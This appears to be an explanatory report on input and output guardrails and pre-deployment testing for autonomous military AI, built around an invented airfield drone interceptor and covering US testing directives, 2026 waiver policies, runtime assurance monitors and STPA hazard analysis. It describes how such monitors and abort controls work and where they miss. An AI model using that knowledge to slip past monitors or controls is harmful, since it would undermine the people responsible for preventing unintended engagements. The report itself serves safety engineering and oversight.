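# Input and output guardrails for autonomous military AI, and their testing before deployment

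## What guardrails are and what they are meant to protect

In the engineering of artificial intelligence (AI), a guardrail is a check outside an AI component that limits what the component may act on or do while it is running. Armed forces put such checks around the AI in weapons and other military systems because the AI itself is hard to predict. An image classifier that has learned from examples contains no line of code that an engineer could read to find out how it will label an aircraft unlike any in its training data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for the people who test such systems for the US military, lists this among the main difficulties of the work: opaque software and AI components perform in unknown ways in scenarios that nobody has tested. When no operator has continuous control, the guidebook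 adds, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers. (The department, often called the Pentagon after its headquarters, has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

An input guardrail inspects data or instructions before the AI component uses them, and can reject them. An output guardrail inspects a proposed action or answer before it takes effect, and can block or replace it. When either guardrail intervenes, the system still has to do something, so engineers must choose a safe fallback in advance, such as holding fire, turning away, or handing the matter to a person.

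Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying out the task. People often use the two words interchangeably. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the advisory body's October 2019 recommendations to the Pentagon, distinguishes between them. Machine learning is the part of AI in which software learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An autonomous machine may run entirely on hand-written rules, and a learned model may only advise people.

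### An interceptor at an airfield

The example used throughout is an invented system in which a small, fast, uncrewed interceptor waits in a launcher beside a military runway. Radar and cameras on the ground track nearby flying objects, a machine-learning classifier labels each track as a drone, a crewed aircraft, a bird or unknown, and planning software sends the interceptor to ram the drones. The interceptor must never attack a crewed aircraft. The sensors pick up 10,000 tracks a month, so a fault that affects one track in a thousand will occur about ten times a month. These figures are also invented, but the type of system is fairly ordinary. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an order on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment.

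For example, a light aeroplane comes in to land at dusk with a dead transponder, the radio device that identifies an aircraft to radar. The radar and a camera measure it, and the input guardrail checks the data before the classifier receives them. It checks whether the readings are fresh, whether the two sensors place the object at the same point in the sky, and whether the picture resembles those the classifier was trained on. (Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution.) If fog had covered the lens, the guardrail would have rejected the picture, the interceptor would have stayed in its launcher, and the operator would have received an alert. But the evening is clear and the data are sound, so they pass.

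The classifier then mislabels the aeroplane as a fixed-wing drone, and the planning software proposes a launch. The output guardrail checks the proposal against a rule that engineers wrote beforehand, which forbids attacks on anything inside the landing corridor. Because the aeroplane is in the corridor, the guardrail blocks the launch and refers the track to the operator. The guardrail keeps the classifier's error from causing a launch but does not correct the label.

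If the interceptor is already in the air when the aeroplane turns into the corridor, the system can no longer hold fire, and the fallback has to be to steer the interceptor away towards empty ground. The output guardrail must therefore repeat its check during the flight and be able to take over the steering. A design in which a simple, trusted monitor switches control from a complex controller to a trusted backup is called runtime assurance.

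The example also shows the limits of such a check. The rule that matters concerns people aboard an aircraft, but the guardrail has only positions, radar returns and pictures to work with. If the classifier mistakes a microlight outside the corridor for a drone, the guardrail does not protect the pilot. This is a miss, because the guardrail should have blocked the attack and did not. A false alarm occurs when a hostile drone flies down the corridor and receives the protection meant for pilots, so that the guardrail blocks an acceptable attack. Engineers could eliminate misses by blocking every launch, but then the airfield would have no defence. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), rules this out. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission,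 not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

### Three things that are not guardrails

Many writers use the word more loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, a governance scheme aimed mainly at clinical research, define guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" on the behaviour of AI. They count input validation and output filters, which fit the definition above, but also the removal of harmful data from a training set and human oversight. This breadth does little harm in a checklist for managers, but it does more in testing, because these measures fail in different ways and need different evidence. In this report, "guardrail" means only a check that runs outside the AI component during operation.

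Behaviour trained into the model is therefore not a guardrail. The interceptor's developers could train the classifier on thousands more pictures of light aircraft until it rarely mistook one for a drone. They should do so, but the improvement would be part of the same model whose errors are the concern, and later training for some other purpose could weaken it. Most of the corridor rule's value comes from not depending on the picture at all, and a guardrail that relied on the same camera and a similar model would be much less independent.

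Rules of use in a policy or contract also differ from guardrails, because they cannot block an action at the moment of use. In early 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Such a clause may give the company grounds to object afterwards. OpenAI also pointed to technical means of enforcement, including classifiers that it would run and update itself. A classifier that can block a request is a guardrail in the narrow sense. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* relays two objections from a source who spoke to The Verge: that the classifiers could not confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike, and that OpenAI could not use them to block an action the government had determined to be legal. The first objection seems right, unless the system also gives the classifiers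 a trustworthy record of the review. The second is hard to judge without the full contract.

Guardrails and human approval are separate safeguards, and neither can replace the other. An operator who approves an attack weighs the situation and is accountable for the decision, but may be tired, rushed or too trusting of the system's display. A guardrail applies the same rule every time but cannot account for anything its designers left out. The two are used together in the fallback, when a guardrail stops an action and refers the decision to a person.

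It is uncertain how much human approval will remain. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 without public disclosure. At present a person initiates actions, but the doctrine's chapter on the future includes a prediction of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice. If practice moves in that direction, a guardrail will often act, or fail to act, before anyone has looked at the action.

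### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is, so a homing missile that steers itself after launch counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its target. The autonomous class includes operator-supervised systems, which let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

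Academic writers tend to speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

The interceptor is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It chooses its own tracks, and an operator at a console can call it off. Switching the system on does not count as selecting drones as the targets, because under the directive a general class of targets, or even a particular model of aircraft, is not a specific target group. One use the directive names is defending an installation with people in it against sudden or massed attack, and supervised systems that do this against equipment have lighter approval requirements.

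Other cases are harder to classify. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which is a specific target group, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then attack the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. The article also describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, which would make it autonomous, but its users have run it as a semi-autonomous weapon, with an operator making the final decision on each attack.

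The terms are even less settled outside the United States. A 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Transformer quotes, found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems and no universal agreement on what the terms mean. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, but they still have no common definition. Just Security lists that disagreement among the reasons they have not reached a binding agreement. The American wording may also change, because a 2026 White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

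### The five principles

If the interceptor had struck the light aeroplane, the result would have been an unintended engagement, which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. The most obvious purpose of a guardrail on a weapon is to prevent such engagements. The wider purpose is to keep AI within the five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted on 21 February 2020. The directive requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with those principles.

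- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology well enough, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
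- Governable: AI capabilities can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it is possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

Guardrails bear most directly on the last two principles. The "well-defined uses" of the reliable principle correspond roughly to what engineers call an operating envelope, the set of conditions for which they have designed and tested a system. An input guardrail can keep the interceptor from acting outside that envelope. The governable principle comes close to describing an output guardrail with a fallback. The Defense Innovation Board's draft came closer still by proposing "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", but the adopted text does not specify who or what disengages the system. The final wording therefore fits either an automatic block on the interceptor's launch or a switch controlled by an operator.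 Turning any of the five principles into a rule that software can check takes much more work.

Adopting principles has not guaranteed that projects follow them. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memorandum with six tenets of "responsible AI", which grew out of its earlier ethical principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and not a department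 instruction. The directive on weapons carries more weight, but it covers only weapons.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of testing

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification. For the interceptor, that might mean checking that the output guardrail blocks every proposed attack inside the landing corridor. Validation means checking whether the specification fits the real use, and a system can pass verification but fail validation. If ambulance helicopters reach the airfield from every direction, for example, a guardrail that works exactly as specified still doesn't protect the helicopters outside the corridor.

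Developmental testing looks for faults while engineers are still building the system and can change it cheaply. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions, such as the airfield's own crew working a night shift with ordinary traffic overhead. The Department of Defense directive requires both, along with verification and validation, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Traditionally, each stage was finished before the next began. The department's 2025 guidebook favours overlapping stages that continue after the system enters service, because developers now revise such systems in short cycles and the results of a single round of tests soon apply only to an older version.

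## What must be tested before deployment, and who can waive it

Rules at four levels govern what the US military must test before it uses a new system. Federal statute is at the top, followed by the Pentagon's own directives, instructions and manuals. A rule's level largely determines who can set it aside. Only Congress can change a statute, but department leaders wrote the other three kinds of rules and can waive them. Almost all the rules specific to autonomous weapons or AI are at these lower levels.

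### From statute to manual

The statute is Title 10 of the United States Code, which governs the armed forces. Section 139 establishes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports on operational testing independently of the offices that buy the weapons. Section 4171 bars a major acquisition programme from moving past low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until initial operational testing is complete. It covers whole programmes and has no separate requirement for guardrails. Whether a programme counts as major depends mostly on its cost, so a cheap interceptor could fall outside the section. The director might still supervise its tests, because the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) allows the director to choose systems for oversight.

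The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is next in force. It requires verification, validation and both kinds of testing, and it sets out what the tests must establish. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and it must finish each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. An output guardrail with a safe fallback is the natural way to build that behaviour. For example, the interceptor would turn away on reaching the airfield boundary. But the directive states the requirement for the weapon as a whole and does not mention guardrails, so engineers may meet it by other means.

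The directive also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation, and the phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who ran its office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

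Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, who must review them before development and again before deployment. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapon System directive* explains that there are several exemptions. The interceptor probably qualifies for one because it is a supervised defence of an airfield, but it must still be tested. The deputy secretary of defense can waive a required review when the military need is urgent. A legislative provision in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons for it, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice could include a classified annex. Outsiders have few other sources of information. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's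 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Instruction 5000.98, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational testing of all kinds of systems. Testers must evaluate equipment that represents what the factory will deliver, operated by trained users, across the full range of conditions and threats expected over the system's lifetime. For the interceptor, this would mean testing with the airfield's own crew, in fog and under radio jamming, against hostile drones whose pilots know about the landing corridor. Programme planners must also allow time and money to correct the faults that testers find and to verify the corrections before the next decision.

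The evaluation again covers the whole system, but a guardrail acts only when something else has gone wrong. If no crewed aircraft enters the corridor during the trials, or the classifier labels every one correctly, the interceptor can pass without its output guardrail having to block a launch. Testers would then have good evidence about the interceptor but almost none about the guardrail. They can stage cases in which the guardrail must block a launch, but the instruction doesn't tell them to.

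The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on the same day, adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate a system against the five ethical principles as part of judging whether it is effective and suitable in operation. The manual refers them to a separate responsible AI toolkit for details. They must also evaluate safety, security and how far people can interpret the model's decisions.

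The manual covers testing of the AI model, the model together with its "supporting components", the team of people and machines, and the system as a whole. It has no separate heading for guardrails, which would presumably count as supporting components. Testers must keep an independent data set that the developers never see, and it must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. This should also test input guardrails, since a good one would reject many of these inputs.

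The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Its drafters concentrated on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, because its test procedures are the most mature. They promised to extend the manual when procedures for the other kinds mature. The manual therefore covers the interceptor's classifier, but it would not cover steering software trained by reinforcement learning or a language model that recommended targets. The general instruction still requires operational testing of such systems, but testers get the least specific direction on the newest kinds of AI. For systems on the oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves any exception to the manual.

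### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy, published as a memorandum of the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed policies on "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and data sharing among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements".

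On a plain reading, that authority covers the directive, the instruction and the manual, since none of them is a statute, but it does not cover Title 10. A large missile programme would therefore still be legally required to complete operational testing, while a small interceptor below the cost threshold could in principle lose every test requirement described above. The strategy does not explain how the board's authority fits with the older arrangements, under which the deputy secretary waives the senior review and the test director approves exceptions to the manual. The board and the test director also have different interests, since the director is independent of the programmes and the board belongs to an under secretary whose job includes getting new technology to the forces. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which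 Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and said that the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks".

In the strategy, Hegseth also directed the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who leads the department's work on AI, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be available for use within 30 days of their public release. The directive makes this speed a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. The department must be able to meet the deadline, but it does not have to put each new model into a weapon within a month. At that pace, testers may have to evaluate a replacement before they have finished evaluating its predecessor.

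The strategy's public text mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor its requirement for human judgement over the use of force. Human Rights Watch has said that the strategy apparently dropped the requirement, but a strategy memo does not cancel a directive by leaving it out. In June President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive, which he would probably not have needed to do if it had lapsed. The concern still has some basis, because Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Officer to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, the board can waive requirements case by case, and there is a classified annex. Hegseth also required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", a demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. A supplier that accepts this wording gives up the chance to write its own requirement for human judgement into the contract.

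Trump gave the order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also makes assurance, including testing, evaluation, verification and validation, one of four pillars of policy. It requires AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Guardrails are one way to do this, although the memorandum does not name them.

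It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review of the directive every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but the order does not require the Pentagon to keep the phrase about human judgement. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence also had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods to White House officials, who would review them before any publication. The strategy and the memorandum do not name the 2024 instruction or the manual, but each orders the department to align its existing AI guidance with it, so those two texts may change too.

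A week after Trump signed, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hurried revision. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum gives no office responsibility for assurance and directs no money to it. They are mostly right, though the memorandum does assign the writing of test methods, partly to the head of the National Security Agency. It assigns nobody to run the tests. They also say the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month, but that deadline comes from the January strategy.

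Another clause of the memorandum could affect who may operate a guardrail. It seeks to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially modify an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The interceptor's corridor rule would not conflict with this clause, because the airfield would own the rule. A supplier that runs blocking classifiers on its own computers, as OpenAI proposed to do, has the kind of capability the clause is meant to exclude. The government could perhaps approve such an arrangement, but it would be accepting that a supplier could stop a military system.

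The Joint Staff's revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg disclosed in June, goes further in its predictions. It says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a passage NDTV carried. This forecast does not approve any weapon or waive any test. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

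Pressure for speed is especially strong for weapons like the interceptor. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his memo on faster counter-drone approvals in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Project Agincourt, another initiative, would change the kind of evidence the Pentagon uses to buy autonomous systems in general. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

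Combat performance is excellent evidence that an interceptor hits drones but weak evidence about its guardrail, because a contest that counts destroyed drones may include no light aircraft with a broken transponder. Unless judges add such cases and penalise wrong launches heavily, the winning design may be the one whose guardrail blocks the fewest launches.

An instruction on military software that took effect on 8 September 2026 adds a check. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The interceptor's output guardrail would surely count as such a function. But the review covers how programmers write and change the code, and does not replace a test of the finished guardrail.

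### The people who check

Testing rules depend on people with the time and authority to apply them. The Pentagon's 2021 memorandum on responsible AI named six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a wider responsible-AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. A 2022 plan divided them into 64 pieces of work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), citing a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the department had not completed 29 of these by April 2026.

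GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, puts the number of AI uses the department had reported at 378. The ten uses it surveyed included automatic target recognition. Four officials reported requirements out of line with the tenets, and three did not know about later monitoring. These counts do not show that the other six complied or that the other seven had monitoring planned, since officials could have given other answers. KJZZ adds that six of the ten had identified risks in using their system in operations. Most of those surveyed had taken at least initial steps on the tenets. Incomplete paperwork is understandable early in a project, but that is also when engineers can most easily write a testable guardrail into the requirements.

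The division that promotes responsible AI across the department had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In August 2025, the department had moved its AI office to the under secretary who would later set up the waiver board. A working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and give the council a charter. It had done neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short to conclude much from that.

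The cuts at the test director's office matter more for weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous strength. The services run most operational tests themselves, so the tests can continue, but there will be fewer independent officials to decide whether a test plan is adequate and tell Congress when it was not. Those officials would be the most likely to notice that a trial had never tested an interceptor's guardrail.

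Congress may also change who does the testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would know the equipment and could test it quickly, but it would also be judging systems it wanted. In October, only the Senate text contained the provision, and by early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the new command as doubtful. The Pentagon still planned to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

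### Rules outside the United States

The main international duty is to review a new weapon's legality. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, lawyers cannot determine this without test results. The legality of using the interceptor near civil air traffic, for example, depends on whether it can tell a drone from a microlight. However, the article prescribes no tests and leaves each state to conduct its own review. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under Pentagon policy.

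The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It has no legal force, but its content comes closer to guardrails than the American rules do. States that endorse it commit to testing military AI throughout its life and to having safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage a system. If a system keeps learning, they should make sure that its critical safety features have not deteriorated.

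Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI, binds the ministry's own staff. Like the American manual, it starts from five ethical principles, though a different five. It relies on risk assessment throughout a project and on named senior officers who answer for responsible AI. Like Directive 3000.09, it has the weakness of being departmental policy, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament.

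The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons have sought agreement on elements of a possible international instrument, with a report due at a treaty review conference in late 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Without a binding agreement, no international rule specifies how much testing an autonomous weapon needs before a state may use it.

### A partly tested system that could save lives now

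The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for testers raises a dilemma that none of these rules settles. Commanders may have a system that has passed only some of its tests but could save lives if used today. For example, hostile drones might start hitting an airfield while the interceptor is halfway through its trials.

The first argument for using it is that waiting also puts people on the ground at risk, and deaths from a drone attack matter as much as deaths from a faulty interceptor. Guns and jammers also endanger aircraft, and commanders use them without demanding proof that they never will. Full testing takes months, during which the enemy changes its drones, so the final report may describe a threat that no longer exists. Operations also yield data that no test range can reproduce. Some of the delay may have little to do with safety. Kane and Chaudhry, who are critical of the present policy,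 still judge that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed should have gone long ago. If a waiver removes an approval step that never exposed a fault, the airfield gets its defence sooner and is no less safe.

The first argument for finishing the tests is that the pilot of the light aeroplane has not agreed to the risk and cannot see it, and a wrong launch is irreversible. Early success is weak evidence of safety, because dangerous misses are rare and an interceptor can destroy fifty drones before it meets the aircraft its guardrail fails to protect. The designers' confidence is also weak evidence, since nobody can read the classifier's errors from its code. Urgency is easy to claim in a war, and if every urgent system skips its tests, skipping them becomes the normal procedure. Haste can also defeat its own purpose. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose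 failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The Pentagon's 2022 plan rests on a similar idea, that responsible development speeds adoption because people trust the result.

How much testing is worth waiting for depends heavily on the threat, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose one attack a month would kill two people on average, and the interceptor would stop four attacks in five. It then saves 1.6 lives a month. Suppose also that the classifier's mistakes lead to two proposed launches a month against crewed aircraft, each with three people aboard, and that any launch the guardrail fails to block kills all three. If the guardrail misses a share *m* of these cases, the interceptor kills 2 × 3 × *m* = 6*m* people a month. It kills as many people as it saves when *m* is about 27 per cent.

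Testers could rule out a miss rate that high fairly quickly. If they stage ten independent challenges, meaning test cases in which the guardrail ought to act, and it acts in all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than 27 per cent of such cases. If an attack comes once in ten years, the interceptor saves about 0.013 lives a month, the break-even miss rate drops to 0.22 per cent, and testers need roughly 1,350 challenges without a miss to reach the same confidence. On these numbers, a few days of well-chosen tests could justify early use at an airfield under fire, but several hundred tests would not be enough at one that is rarely attacked.

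This calculation treats a death that one's own weapon causes as equal to a death that one fails to prevent, which neither the law nor most people's morality does. It also conflicts with the rule that the interceptor must never attack a crewed aircraft, and it assumes that the staged cases resemble the real ones. Still, it suggests that the worst waiver is one that removes the guardrail's tests along with everything else, since even in an emergency ten challenges take little time and could reveal a guardrail that barely works.

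Commanders could also deploy the interceptor early but limit its use, either by having a person approve every launch or by operating it only when they have closed the airfield to other traffic, and widen its use as results come in. Either measure reduces the number of crewed aircraft that depend on an unproven guardrail. Human approval works only if the operator has time to look at each track, which a large attack may not allow. Closing the airfield does not help if the drones come when aircraft must fly. Early deployment under either limit would need a waiver that states its limits and end date.

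## Turning ethical principles into rules a machine can check

Testers need a way to judge whether a guardrail passed each test, and the Pentagon's five ethical principles do not provide one. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, the principles have no clear, established standards for implementation or testing, and written requirements do not describe ethical behaviour in ways that testers can check by experiment. Agencies also interpret the principles differently. Engineers therefore have to turn a word such as "governable" into a statement that is true or false of a particular flight before anyone can build or test a guardrail.

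The guidebook illustrates the difficulty with a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who do not specialise in autonomy often specify too much and write requirements that conflict, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". If they list the objects to avoid, the list omits anything placed on the bench later. Other teams remove nearly all the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer with only a general aim. Engineers could make the same mistakes with the interceptor. A ban on approaching any aircraft would stop it from ramming drones, and a list of protected aircraft types would omit any home-built aeroplane that appears later.

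### From "governable" to a guardrail

Engineers can turn a principle into a guardrail by first identifying a hazard, which is a state of the system that could lead to harm. They then write a requirement that rules out the hazard, attach a condition that testers can measure, and build a guardrail that enforces the condition.

The governable principle calls for the ability to disengage a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. One hazard is that the interceptor keeps flying at a crewed aircraft after the operator has called off the attack. The engineers might therefore require it to break off an attack on command. An interceptor that took ten seconds to do so would comply, so they add a measurable condition that it must turn away within one second of an abort command. The guardrail is a small onboard program that takes over steering from the planning software when the command arrives.

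Testers would still need more detail. If the one-second limit is measured from when the signal reaches the interceptor, it excludes any delay in the radio link, so it should be measured from when the operator presses the button. "Turn away" needs a minimum change of direction. The engineers must also state the speeds, winds and levels of jamming at which the condition applies.

An abort command that takes effect within one second can still come too late. Suppose the interceptor flies at 60 metres a second towards a light aeroplane approaching head-on at 50, and its tightest turn has a radius of 120 metres. The two close by 110 metres during the one-second delay, and by about another 190 metres before the turn has taken the interceptor 50 metres off to the side. An abort command given when they are less than about 300 metres apart is too late to give that clearance, even though the interceptor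 meets the one-second condition. If an operator needs three seconds to notice the danger and react, the gap closes by a further 330 metres. An abort command therefore cannot replace the output guardrail's own check during the flight, which must turn the interceptor away before the gap to a crewed aircraft falls to 300 metres.

Jamming creates a conflict that engineers can't settle by calculation. If the interceptor turns away whenever it loses the radio link, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can call it off. A commander has to choose, and the requirement should record the choice. The guidebook recommends checking requirements for such conflicts and documenting the operating conditions they assume. It also recommends defining which responsibilities belong to the autonomous software, to runtime assurance and to the part of the system that manages faults.

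### What software can check and what needs an audit

Governable is the easiest of the five principles to check during operation, because much of it concerns what the machine does at a given moment. But only an audit can establish whether operators know when to press the abort button and have practised doing so.

The reliable principle divides fairly cleanly into what software can check before each launch and what requires statistics from many tests. Software can compare the wind, visibility and sensor condition with the operating envelope, and block any launch outside it. The tests are needed to establish whether the interceptor works often enough inside the envelope, which a single flight cannot show.

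Traceability depends mostly on records. A guardrail can block a launch if the recorder has failed, but an auditor must judge whether the records explain why a launch happened, which version of the classifier was running and what data its developers had trained it on. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) warn that it may be impossible to require operating logs from disposable systems. The interceptor destroys itself when it rams a drone, so it would have to transmit its log during the flight.

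The equitable principle concerns bias, which shows up only across many decisions. Labelling one microlight as a drone is an error, but a classifier that makes this error ten times as often with microlights as with airliners, because its training pictures included few microlights, is biased. An auditor needs many labelled cases to find such a bias. Engineers can then add a guardrail that requires stronger evidence before an attack on anything small and slow. The guidebook's own examples concern unjust discrimination by characteristics such as race, religion, age or sex, which matters more for systems that classify people.

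Software can check less of the "responsible" principle than of any other. The interceptor can refuse to arm until a qualified operator has logged in, but a log-in is poor evidence of the operator's judgement and care. Stumborg and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can measure what is "appropriate" in the policy phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement". Commanders and investigators have to assess it case by case.

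### Methods for finding the rules

An interceptor that ignores an abort command is an obvious hazard, but finding less obvious ones takes a method. The method with the best published evidence is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

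Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might occur. In the interceptor's case, asking about duration shows a gap in the abort rule, because an interceptor could turn away within one second, resume the attack three seconds later and still comply. In the last step, analysts might find that the operator never pressed the button because the console displayed only the classifier's label, "drone".

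Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe using STPA on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that machine-learning software first flew in July 2023. The analysts treated the AI as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safety mechanisms around it could handle this. The work took eleven days in three sessions, including training. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues after the aircraft had been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, and these led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For example, the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the AI was doing, and a display could read "autonomy mode" when the AI was not in control.

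Because the mandatory processes came before the STPA analysis, the 50 issues are good evidence that STPA can find problems ordinary reviews miss. They do not show that the changes prevented an accident, or how many of the issues another method would have found in eleven days. The design was already final, so the changes were made to procedures. Bowers and Thomas call such remedies heavy-handed and recommend doing the analysis during design.

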